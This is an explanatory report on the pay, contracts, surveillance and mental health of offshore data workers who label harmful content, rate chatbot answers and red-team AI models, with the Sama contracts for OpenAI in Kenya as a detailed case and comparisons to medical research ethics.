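# Fair Treatment of Offshore Data Workers Who Label Harmful Content and Test AI Models for Safety

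## How human judgments are used to make AI models safer, and who supplies them

Data work is the paid labour of labelling, rating, writing and testing the material that companies use to build and check AI systems. Some of it has nothing to do with safety, such as drawing boxes around pedestrians so that a self-driving car can recognise them. But a good deal of it helps stop chatbots and image generators from producing harmful material, which requires people to read, look at or deliberately provoke such material. The AI company that orders the work and uses the results (the client lab) seldom employs these people itself and instead buys their judgments from an outsourcing firm, which may be a company with offices and supervisors or an online platform. Many of the workers live in countries with low wages and weak labour protection. Content moderators, who review posts on social media platforms,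 often do similar work for the same outsourcing firms.

Whether this arrangement treats the workers fairly is a moral question, and writers on medical research ethics have debated a closely related one since the 1990s. The answer also depends on what the workers do and how much of their work the client lab controls.

### Safety labelling

A safety filter is a model that estimates the probability that a passage of text or an image belongs to a forbidden category. Companies run such filters on users' requests, on a chatbot's answers and on raw training data. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built one. OpenAI started with a taxonomy of undesired content (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment) and a set of labelling instructions. Such instructions have to settle many awkward cases,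 such as whether a newspaper's account of a massacre is violent content or whether a question about contraception is sexual.

The data worker reads one passage after another on a screen and, following the instructions, marks the categories that each one fits, if any. Each labeled passage is of little use by itself. In training, the filter assigns each passage a probability *p* of being harmful. The penalty is −log *p* if the worker marked the passage harmful and −log(1 − *p*) if the worker marked it harmless. For a passage marked harmful, a filter that gave a probability of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 2.3, while one that gave 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.1. The training software adjusts the filter's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty across all passages. If that goes well, the filter reproduces the workers' judgments on text that no worker has read.

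Most text is harmless, so a random sample would contain few examples of the rarest and worst categories. To train OpenAI's filter, Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which a partly trained filter searches a large pool of text for the passages most worth labelling. This improves the filter, but the text that workers label is likely, by design, to contain far more abuse than ordinary traffic does.

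*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) notes that Kenyan employees of the outsourcing firm Sama classified disturbing content of this kind for ChatGPT's systems. Labelling images can require even closer contact with disturbing material. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, told the news agency AFP that labellers zoom into the wounds of dead people to outline them (Rojas, 2025, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*). This work was meant to teach a system to write autopsy reports, so a definition of hazardous data work that covered only safety labelling would exclude it.

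### Preference data

Filters can only block or flag content, so client labs collect preference data to change how a chatbot answers. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker who had used Outlier, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, described the task as checking and comparing two AI models' answers to the same prompt. The worker chooses between the answers, sometimes adding a note on how strong the preference is and why.

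From many such choices the lab trains a reward model, which gives any answer *A* a numerical score *r(A)*. The usual formula links scores to choices like this:

P(worker prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that workers will choose A about 73% of the time. If A leads by three points, the prediction rises to 95%. Training sets the scores so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The chatbot then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the lab adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score highly. This process can make the chatbot safer when the prompts include harmful requests. For example, if workers consistently prefer answers that decline to help someone hurt a neighbour, those refusals score highly, and the chatbot will tend to decline in conversations that no worker has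 seen.

Preference work does not have to be distressing. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which documents an open dataset from the chip company Nvidia, reports that the dataset's prompts and answers contained no unsafe content, because an earlier stage of collection had excluded it. But a dataset meant to teach a model how to respond to dangerous requests has to include such requests.

### Red-teaming

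Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developers can find and fix the weakness. The worker is given a topic or type of harm to probe, writes messages in a chat window, reads the replies and records whether the model failed and how badly. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) treats red-teaming as a way of assessing models and deals separately with the training that corrects them. In practice, a lab can use the transcripts for both. It can count the failures to assess the model, and it can pair each failed exchange with a better answer and train the chatbot on the pair, or add the exchange to the examples used to train a filter.

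Here the worker writes part of the harmful material, whereas a labeller only reads it. According to court documents that Rojas saw, plaintiffs in American lawsuits against Scale AI cited conversations they had to hold with a chatbot about suicide, poisoning and murder. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases but acknowledged that some of its work includes sensitive content. It said workers always receive a warning beforehand and can stop a task at any time.

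*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, reports that data workers increasingly evaluate chatbots already in use, and that part of the job is to check that the chatbots don't give instructions for violence or self-harm.

### From client lab to worker

Silva searched public sources for the companies that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia and found at least 30. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft appeared to use 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, though much of the work is done in poorer countries.

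Outsourcing firms come in two main forms. At a business process outsourcing company, or BPO, human managers supervise staff, often in an office. On a crowdwork platform, software hands out tasks to people whom the platform treats as independent contractors. Muldoon (2024), in *A typology of artificial intelligence data work*, argues that loose terms such as "ghost work" and "microwork" hide important differences like these. Some firms are hard to classify. Silva lists the Australian company Appen as a BPO, while *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) counts it among the platforms through which Egyptians find tasks as independent providers.

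More companies may stand between the lab and the worker. Some contracts pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines or through shell companies in tax havens, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*. Workers hired this way often can't tell whom they are working for. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites an investigation in which Kenyan labellers on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned the platform.

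The client lab and the outsourcing firm both shape the worker's day. The lab chooses the material or the topics and, as OpenAI did for its filter, draws up the categories that labellers apply. It agrees a price with the outsourcing firm, which usually sets each worker's rate. Scale AI calculated pay for the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators from factors including the project, the skills required and the regional cost of living. But a lab can set a minimum itself: Anthropic told Rojas that it requires a rate of at least $16 an hour for data labellers. The outsourcing firm also enforces quotas, and a manager who spoke to Pidoux and colleagues had to hold his team to 50 tasks a day. The client's deadline and price limit how generous the firm can be with such targets.

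A client has more bargaining power when an outsourcing firm depends on it for much of its revenue. Silva found single clients that accounted for between 14% and 48% of an outsourcing firm's revenue. In 2023, US-based workers who were training Google's model through Appen won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. The following year Google, then the source of roughly 30% of Appen's revenue, ended the contract. Google gave efficiency as its reason, and the timing doesn't prove that Appen lost the work because of the pay rise, but other outsourcing firms could still conclude that raising pay might lose them a client.

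*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes outsourcing as a way for AI producers to profit from data workers' labour without any duty to manage them, oversee them or decide their pay. This is an accurate description of the legal arrangement, and the companies rely on it. When GlobalLogic, a contractor on Google's Gemini, dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025, Google's spokesman told Rojas that employment conditions were GlobalLogic's responsibility as the employer. But the description understates how much control the companies have. A client that chooses the material, can set a minimum rate and can end the contract has a large say in working conditions, even if it isn't the legal employer.

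### How many workers there are, and where

Nobody has counted these workers. The most widely repeated figure, 154 to 435 million, comes from a World Bank study, *Working Without Borders* (Datta and Chen, 2023), and covers online gig workers of every kind. The lower number is based on web scraping and website traffic and covers registered workers. The upper number is extrapolated from a web survey in 17 countries and includes people for whom gig work is secondary or marginal. Datta and Chen warned that no reliable data sources exist. Du and Okolo mistakenly give the range, slightly rounded, as the World Bank's estimate of "data laborers". A companion World Bank note, *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?*, puts microwork alone at almost 156 million people, but microwork also includes many small online tasks unrelated to AI. The sociologist Antonio Casilli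 doubted even the original claim, as the title of his 2023 piece, *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, suggests.

A rough calculation shows that the number of data workers must be far smaller than 154 million. The consultancy Grand View Research valued the market for data labelling at $3.77 billion in 2024. Divided among 154 million people, that is about $24 each for the year, even if the outsourcing firms kept nothing. The market estimate is uncertain. Oxford Economics' *Impact of Data Annotation* (2025), which Scale AI hosts on its website, puts the American market alone at between $2.7 billion and $5.0 billion for the same year. But even doubling or tripling the revenue would not make 154 million workers plausible. GIZ's *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a study from Germany's development agency, puts the number in the "millions", which is about as precise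 as the evidence allows.

Adding up the platforms' own figures would not help much in estimating how many people do this work. Outlier claims more than 100,000 workers, and in July 2025 the platform Mindrift celebrated having 10,000 members on its chat server, according to Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025). Many of Mindrift's members had no tasks. People also register with several platforms at once. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, has worked for more than 20 such companies since 2017.

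The workers' locations are a little clearer. Large American developers rely on workers in Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela, among other countries, according to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*. Former employees estimated that 10,000 or more people in the Philippines worked on Remotasks alone, according to a 2023 report reproduced on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Philippines* page. For Africa, Pidoux and colleagues, who include members of a content moderators' union, identified 17 firms active in 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Their map is a useful guide to where outsourcing firms operate, but the accompanying headcounts are not credible as counts of data workers (one firm is listed with just over three million employees). Almost all of the 81 people they surveyed were content moderators, most of them in Kenya.

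Preference data comes from a different mix of countries. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), on a later Nvidia dataset, breaks its annotators down by country and type of task. India supplied 19.9% of those who judged computer code but only 2.8% of those who judged general answers, while Canada supplied 10.8% of the general group. Kenya, which features prominently in press coverage of data work, appears only among the multilingual annotators, at 0.6%. One dataset can't represent the whole industry, but this one suggests that findings about safety labellers in Nairobi may not apply to preference raters.

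### What AI feedback and experts have replaced

Client labs have found two ways to rely less on offshore generalists. One is to have a model do the judging. In 2022 Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares two answers against written principles. Its choices replace human judgments about harm, though people still judged helpfulness. Nobody outside the labs can say how far they have since moved in this direction. Silva reports that in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta would not disclose which human annotation services they used. Models may be unable to do all of the judging. Du and Okolo point to Sheng, a fast-changing variety of Swahili spoken in Kenya, as the kind of language that automated moderation handles badly. They also cite a leaked Facebook document, according to which algorithms wrongly removed nonviolent Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of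 the time.

The other is to hire experts. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese-language feature, explains the technical cause of this change. Training on ratings produced chatbots that sounded clever but were not reliable enough to be useful. Software was an exception, since a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work. A model can then grade any number of answers against those criteria, which combines expert labour with AI feedback.

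Mercor, a start-up that recruits such professionals, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages over $130 each. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have offered lawyers $400 an hour. The workforce at this level includes laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers and new holders of advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

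Offshore generalists still do some of this work. The Pulitzer Center's reporters collected more than 5,770 Mindrift advertisements for "AI tutors" and similar roles from March to July 2025. The advertisements covered 62 countries, among which South Africa ranked third. Mindrift sets its rates partly by each region's cost of living. In June 2025 its sister platform was still advertising basic annotation jobs in India and South Africa. Casilli told the reporters that he saw no real shift, because in more than ten years of research his team had kept meeting people with master's degrees and doctorates who were training very simple systems. Kinyua said that an annotator with a PhD earns the same as all the others.

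Individual countries do lose work. Gold reported that Remotasks cut off access for workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024. Yet Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, found Kenyans still doing AI training, content moderation and the human labour behind sex chatbots. This suggests that the expert tier has grown alongside the older one without displacing it. The work that remains offshore includes image annotation, moderation and much of the sexual and violent material.

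### Research ethics

Medical research earlier faced a similar arrangement, in which a sponsor from a rich country obtains something valuable from people in a poor one, at some risk to them. Its rules grew largely out of scandals. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024, puts the interests of participants above those of science. In the United States, the decisive case was the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers followed some 400 Black men with syphilis for four decades and withheld treatment. Congress then created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 rests on respect for persons (hence informed consent), beneficence (a defensible balance of harm and benefit) and justice in deciding who bears the burdens. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), founded by the World Health Organization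 and UNESCO, has issued guidelines since 1982 that pay particular attention to research in poorer countries. These documents protect research participants, known as human subjects, and whether data workers qualify is disputed.

A separate literature on trials in poor countries developed after 1997. In 1994, researchers in the United States and France had shown that a long course of the drug zidovudine cut the transmission of HIV from mother to child by about two thirds. Few health services in Africa or South-East Asia could afford it, so sponsors from rich countries tested shorter, cheaper courses there and gave some of the women a placebo. Critics objected that no ethics committee would have allowed this in the sponsors' own countries. Defenders answered that the women would have received nothing without the trials, and that a placebo comparison was the quickest way to learn whether a treatment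 those countries could afford was better than none.

Much of the argument since then has concerned four ideas. Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen even when that person consents and benefits. Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it distorts a person's judgment and leads them to accept a serious risk they should refuse. The standard of care is the level of treatment a sponsor owes participants during the research. Post-trial obligations are what the sponsor owes participants and their community after the study ends.

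## What the work pays and how it is contracted

### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

The best-documented case of safety labelling is Sama's work for OpenAI in Kenya in late 2021 and early 2022. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, is based on hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers. Both companies contested some of Perrigo's findings in their replies to him.

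OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama split about three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, ranging from about 100 words to well over 1,000. The labels helped train a filter that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT.

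The contracts set a price of $12.50 for each hour of work. Most of the workers were agents, the most junior grade, with a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month (about $170). Agents also received a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for meeting targets such as speed and accuracy. After tax, an agent took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could earn up to $2. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time. (The comparison is a little harsh on Sama, because a legal minimum is a figure before tax.)

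Sama gave a different range, $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top. Its lowest figure is two cents above the most an agent could earn according to Perrigo, and below the minimum wage for a receptionist. Both accounts could be accurate if the upper end of Sama's range covers team leaders or other senior staff.

The disagreement about workload is larger. Three workers said Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama put the number at 70. A worker would have had nearly eight minutes per passage at Sama's figure and about two minutes at 250. Most people need around four minutes to read 1,000 words, so a worker could have reached 250 only if most of the passages were short. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay, and that it had understood workers could refuse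 any task without penalty.

The $12.50 rate was between six and nine times what the labellers took home. Sama replied that the rate covered all its costs, including infrastructure, staff benefits, and the salaries of the project's quality analysts and team leaders. The gap between the rate and the labellers' pay therefore doesn't show how much was profit, which matters for judging whether the price was unfair.

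### How the contracts ended

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for a separate OpenAI project to collect sexual and violent images. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents each. According to a billing document that Perrigo saw, some were in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse, and others showed rape or graphic death.

The companies disagree about how this happened. Sama said the original agreement did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent instructions mentioning illegal categories only after the work had begun. Sama's East African staff objected, and the company stopped the pilot and gave notice on all its other work for OpenAI. It also dismissed the employees who had accepted the request without proper checks. OpenAI confirmed it had received 1,400 images but blamed a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted images of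 child sexual abuse, and could not confirm whether the files contained any because it had not opened them.

Four employees said managers gave them another reason for ending the OpenAI work, TIME's 14 February investigation into Sama's content moderation for Facebook. Three days after the investigation was published, Sama's chief executive wrote to senior colleagues that the company would wind down its work for OpenAI. The timing supports the employees' account, but the image pilot took place in the same month, and Sama may well have ended the work for both reasons.

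Sama delivered its last batch of labels in March 2022, eight months early. OpenAI later valued the contracts at about $150,000 over the whole partnership. At $12.50 an hour, that would pay for 12,000 hours, or about 37 nine-hour shifts for each of 36 workers. The project had run for around four months, so either the teams did not work on it full time throughout, or Sama did not bill for every hour.

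One worker recalled that when Sama's human resources staff said the company no longer wanted to expose workers to such material, the workers answered that the job was how they provided for their families. Sama moved most of them to lower-paid projects without the explicit-content bonus, and the others lost their jobs. The bonus had made up 29% of an agent's fixed pay. In January 2023 Sama announced that it was leaving content moderation and language work, eliminating about 200 jobs in Nairobi. More recent findings about conditions at Sama therefore mostly concern ordinary annotation, such as labelling images for self-driving cars.

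### Pay in Kenya since then

Later evidence comes mainly from surveys that mix safety labelling with other data work. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 134 data workers in Kenya. The ten-question online form went out on a messaging channel run by a workers' collective. Among the respondents, 120 labelled data and 67 moderated content, with many doing both. Before tax, 104 earned less than $300 a month, including 62 who earned less than $200, compared with a Kenyan average of $540. Short hours explain some of the low pay, since 28 respondents worked less than 30 hours a week, but about half worked between 40 and 60.

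The survey also asked how often people saw graphic content, which bears more directly on safety labelling. Sixty saw it every day and another 25 every other day. They did not consistently earn more than the rest, even after Wilson and colleagues accounted for hours and experience. This suggests that the $70 bonus on the OpenAI project was not standard practice. But the sample is small and the pay bands are wide, so individual firms may still pay such bonuses without the results showing it.

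The survey's finding on direct employment looks doubtful. The form asked whether people had worked directly for a large technology company, without an outsourcing firm in between, and 51 named OpenAI. Some of them probably worked for an outsourcing firm and named its client. Some of the moderators whom Pidoux and colleagues surveyed showed the same confusion, listing both an outsourcing firm and a social media platform as their employer.

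Those moderators reported somewhat higher pay. Of the 58 who answered the question, 34 had earned between $251 and $500 a month, 13 had earned less, nine had earned more and two did not want to say. Most respondents were unemployed when they took the survey, so they were often describing past jobs. Every question was optional because respondents feared retaliation.

Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates companies on how they treat workers, provides an employer's pay figure for ordinary annotation. It examined Sama's operations in Kenya and Uganda through company documents, meetings with managers and interviews with 32 current or recent workers, but Sama did not give the researchers access to its sites there or let them survey the whole workforce. In August 2025, during the assessment, Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings a month, about $238. That is almost exactly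 what an agent on the OpenAI project received more than three years earlier, including the bonus for explicit material.

Sama says it bases its wages on an established method for estimating a living wage. But the company left out dependants when it calculated food costs, and food is usually the largest expense in a poor household. The new salary is therefore lower than independent estimates of what a worker with a family needs. Workers told Fairwork that they lived hand to mouth, and some relied on loans.

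WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) shows how pay can meet a legal minimum and still be too low. WageIndicator, a foundation that collects wage data, surveyed 57 workers with Kenya's Data Labelers Association. At the time, the industry was struggling with the effects of Meta's decision to end its contract with Sama, which left more than 1,000 people without jobs. In the month before the survey, women had earned an average of 21,850 shillings from their main platform or employer and men 26,107 (around $200). When pay was adjusted for hours, 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, though no minimum wage legally covers data work.

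Only two in ten of the men and none of the women earned enough to live on, as measured by the foundation's "living tariff", which includes costs that self-employed people must bear themselves, such as internet access, electricity and insurance. A worker's total income may be higher than these figures, because many people hold more than one job. Michael Geoffrey Asia, whom Koebler interviewed in Nairobi, annotated pornographic video for eight hours a day and then started a second shift as the human behind AI sex chatbots.

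Researchers found all four groups of Kenyan workers wholly or partly through workers' organisations, which are more likely to reach people with grievances. The research teams also overlap. Mophat Okinyi, a former labeller and quality analyst at Sama who now organises data workers, co-authored both the Wilson and Pidoux surveys. These links seem to matter little for pay levels, because Sama's own minimum of $238 falls within the most common pay band in the Wilson survey, $200 to $300. They could matter more for questions about bullying or fear, because there are no company figures to check the answers against.

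### Pay on platforms in other countries

On crowdwork platforms, hourly rates can be a poor guide to what people earn in a month. *Data Work in Egypt* reports a survey of several hundred people who work on such platforms. They transcribe audio, annotate images, rate advertisements and sometimes "like" posts, so the survey is weak evidence about safety labelling. Respondents earned $1.22 an hour on average, slightly more than Egypt's average hourly rate of $1.01. But they worked on the platforms for only 12.3 hours a week and earned about $59 a month, less than half the national minimum wage. Three quarters still depended on this money to pay their bills.

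Workers' incomes also varied widely from month to month. The survey measured how much each person's earnings varied over three months, and the largest group had a standard deviation greater than their average monthly income. This happens when most of the money arrives in a single month. Workers could also have difficulty collecting their pay. One respondent said that Clickworker, an intermediary, held pay from Microsoft's platform UHRS for 39 days before sending it to PayPal. Another 120 people had used unofficial go-betweens in the United Arab Emirates to receive what the platforms owed them.

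Silva cites a 2025 investigation by the news site Equal Times, in which Filipinos who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale AI reported being paid less than the legal minimum, with no health insurance or paid leave. Scale AI told Silva that workers on its Remotasks platform are independent contractors who choose their own hours, and that it has safeguards to keep their earnings at or above local minimum wages. The company gave AFP (2025) a similar assurance about its hourly rates.

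These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the platform pays by the task. If a platform wants to pay $2 an hour and assumes that a task takes ten minutes, it will offer about 33 cents for the task. A worker who needs 20 minutes earns $1 an hour, and one who also spends 20 minutes looking for the task earns 50 cents an hour. The company would calculate the pay as $2 an hour in every case.

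### Unpaid time

Employees of outsourcing firms also work unpaid hours. Workers at Sama told Fairwork that time spent correcting rejected tasks, in meetings and even in wellness sessions could go unpaid. In response, Sama rewrote its overtime policy to count all of these as work. In a survey of moderators by Pidoux and colleagues, 27 of 61 had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 said they worked more than eight.

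Platform workers spend much of their unpaid time finding work and qualifying for it. Women in the WageIndicator survey did an average of 20 unpaid hours a month. Of the men, 28% reported unpaid training, administration or contact with potential clients. Joan Kinyua of the Data Labelers Association described sitting at a laptop for hours without knowing when a task would arrive. Silva notes that workers on crowdwork platforms are paid for a finished task only if the client approves it.

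Many American data workers also wait for tasks without pay. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, drew on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when there were no tasks.

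The effect on wages is easy to work out:

effective hourly pay = hourly rate × paid hours / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

The median American respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting each week would reduce the effective hourly rate to $13.59, and eight would reduce it to $11.76. Unpaid training would lower it further.

CWA concludes that American data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. The evidence supports this for insecurity and unpaid waiting. Only 23% of the respondents had health insurance from their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance. But the American median pay in dollars is more than ten times what an agent on the OpenAI project took home and about twelve times the Egyptian average, although a dollar buys much more in Nairobi or Cairo. Silva also cites a worldwide Fairwork survey in which crowdworkers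 in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions than those in rich ones, even when they did the same tasks for the same client and performed just as well.

### What the contracts contain

Workers often have no copy of their own contract. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) got around this by using European data protection law, which lets people request the personal data a company holds about them. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris and Sama has an office in the Netherlands, so the researchers argued that the law covered their African workers. Five former workers sent requests, three to Teleperformance and two to Sama. After months of correspondence, four of them had a contract or letter of appointment. The sample is tiny and concerns content moderators, but the documents came from the companies, so they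 don't depend on anyone's memory.

The hiring documents described the jobs misleadingly. Teleperformance hired one worker as a "Swahili customer service representative" and told him that he would only be translating, but he ended up moderating content and training new staff. Sama gave one of its moderators a description of duties that did not use the words "content moderation" or mention traumatic material. James Oyange says in *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) that he had expected a customer service job at a call centre. He co-wrote the contract study, so his story is not fully independent evidence, but the job titles in the contracts support it.

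The two Teleperformance contracts with pay figures set monthly salaries of 30,000 and 36,000 shillings. Sama's moderators received 40,000 plus an allowance of 20,000, about twice what an agent on the OpenAI project earned, including the explicit-content bonus. Both firms offered performance bonuses of up to 20% of gross salary, but the contracts didn't state the targets. One moderator at Sama received a performance rating of zero and a pay rise in the same document.

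Many contracts were short. One of the Teleperformance workers had a three-month contract. At Sama, a moderator's contract was renewed twice for a year, then for a week, then for three months. In the larger survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 15 of 63 people had contracts of less than three months, and 14 of them had worked for Sama. Seven people had no contract.

Fairwork found that by 2025 Sama had started matching fixed-term contracts to the length of the client's project, so people on long projects had more security than before. But it still offered no permanent contracts, even to workers who had been there for years. Between contracts, workers go "on the bench", which means waiting without wages for a new contract that may never come. Sama pays no severance when it lets a fixed-term contract lapse. Workers said that fear of the bench made them work longer hours and kept them from complaining.

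In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), moderators at an unnamed large American outsourcing firm in Nairobi described spending months "on the bench", without an assigned project. As a sign that conditions have started to improve modestly, WageIndicator reports that the outsourcing firm CloudFactory now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects.

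Confidentiality clauses make it harder for workers to object to their pay and contract terms. Sama's agreements covered information about its employees and operations, which in practice could include working hours and performance standards. They remained in force for five years after a worker left and allowed Sama to seek a court order against anyone who broke them. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that such terms serve to control workers as much as to protect business secrets. Silva cites reporting by Intercept Brasil that a platform Google used in Brazil made workers give up the right to take collective legal action.

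Contractors have even less protection. The Global Fairness Initiative's *GFI Report Exposes Systematic Labor Violations in Global Data Supply Chains* (2026) alleges that companies in East Africa often misclassify data workers as independent contractors to keep them outside labour law. That intent is hard to prove, but contractor status frequently leaves workers without the right to organise.

### Monitoring and loss of access

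Kenyan moderators told AlgorithmWatch, in interviews and a survey conducted in encrypted messaging groups, that outsourcing firms used software to record their tasks per hour, error rates, decision speed and idle time. The scores affected their bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. A moderator from Tigray in Ethiopia said that during the war there he had to judge many ambiguous posts about his own region. Hard cases like these lowered moderators' scores and therefore their bonuses.

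Safety labellers face much the same difficulty. In March 2022 a Sama worker on the OpenAI project asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence if the rape victim in it later appears to consent. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply. Sama paid commission for speed as well as accuracy, so stopping to ask could cost a worker money, even though a filter depends most on careful labels when passages are unclear.

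Sama stopped using screen-monitoring software in 2023. Two years later, workers told Fairwork that supervisors constantly walked the floor, and one said that managers controlled even visits to the toilet. Sama has since introduced an automated system that sets daily targets from the team's average performance. It intends the system to keep targets achievable within normal hours, but if workers speed up to avoid missing them, the average may rise, and the targets with it. Wilson and colleagues cite interviews with annotators in India and Madagascar who also described pervasive surveillance and rising productivity demands.

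A platform can close a worker's account or stop offering tasks. One Egyptian worker recalled that people were banned after they complained together about a rate cut, according to *Data Work in Egypt*. Sometimes a platform withdraws from a whole country, as Remotasks did from Kenya and Nigeria. Its owner, Scale AI, neither warned nor paid the workers there, according to Tighanimine and colleagues.

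## Psychological harm from labelling and red-teaming

Most research on this subject covers content moderators, who often judge real images and videos, and less covers safety labellers or red-teamers. According to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025), only a few very recent studies had tried to measure or improve even moderators' wellbeing, and researchers did not agree on what to measure.

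Psychiatrists accept that seeing other people's suffering on a screen can cause post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include intrusive memories, constant alertness and avoidance of reminders. Since 2013, the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, has allowed the diagnosis after repeated or extreme exposure to details of traumatic events through pictures or electronic media, if the exposure is part of the person's job.

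### Surveys of content moderators

*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024) reports widely quoted figures from an anonymous online survey by Ruth Spence and colleagues. They recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and encouraged them to pass the survey on. Of the 213 people who started it, 188 completed the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of psychological distress over the past week, scored from 0 to 40. Of those, 53.0% scored above the cut-off that separates clinical from non-clinical groups, 34.6% were in the moderate-to-severe range, and 6.9% were in the healthy range.

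*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025), an article on the mental health of red-teamers, misreports these numbers by giving the share with moderate to severe distress as 93.1%. That is the share of everyone outside the healthy range, including people (about 40% of the sample) who did not score above the clinical cut-off.

Moderators who saw distressing content every day had higher distress scores than those who saw it less than once a month. But when Spence and her colleagues controlled for working conditions, the frequency of exposure no longer made a statistically significant difference. Moderators with supportive colleagues and feedback about the value of their work were less distressed, and those who felt bad about taking breaks were more distressed. Good conditions may protect moderators, or distressed moderators may feel less supported and guiltier about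 breaks. A survey taken at one point in time can't separate the two explanations.

The survey is a poor guide to offshore work. The largest group of respondents (45%) lived in Europe, and the average respondent had been in the job for more than four years. So few lived in Africa that the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Self-selection could also have skewed the results either way, because people harmed by the job may have been more eager to respond, while some of the worst affected had probably quit.

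Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, reduced the first problem by surveying a single company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. About 80% of its moderators took part, and 62.5% of the 160 participants were in Asia. Of the participants, 24.4% were in the moderate-to-severe range. A third scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression, compared with almost half in the earlier survey.

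Self-selection may have inflated the earlier figures, but conditions at the company were also unusually mild. Only 28.7% of its moderators saw distressing content daily, and 44% saw it less than once a month or never. The company had a wellbeing service designed for moderators, and it gave researchers access, which the worst employers are unlikely to do.

Neither survey measured people before they started the job. Spence and DeMarco compared their average score of 10.7 with an average of 4.7 among 535 adults in the general population, but that sample is older and a poor match for young workers in Asia. Their respondents may also have been less willing to admit distress. Contrary to the general picture, half of the 89 people who had moved from customer support to moderation said their wellbeing had improved. A job can cause distress and still be better than the previous one, so a high distress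 score doesn't show that a worker would have been happier in another job.

### Diagnostic interviews and a comparison group

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines who worked for a large technology company's contractors. They completed standard questionnaires for PTSD, depression, physical symptoms and substance use. In this sample and a smaller American one, about 26% had scores that indicated probable PTSD, and between 42% and 49% had scores that indicated probable depression.

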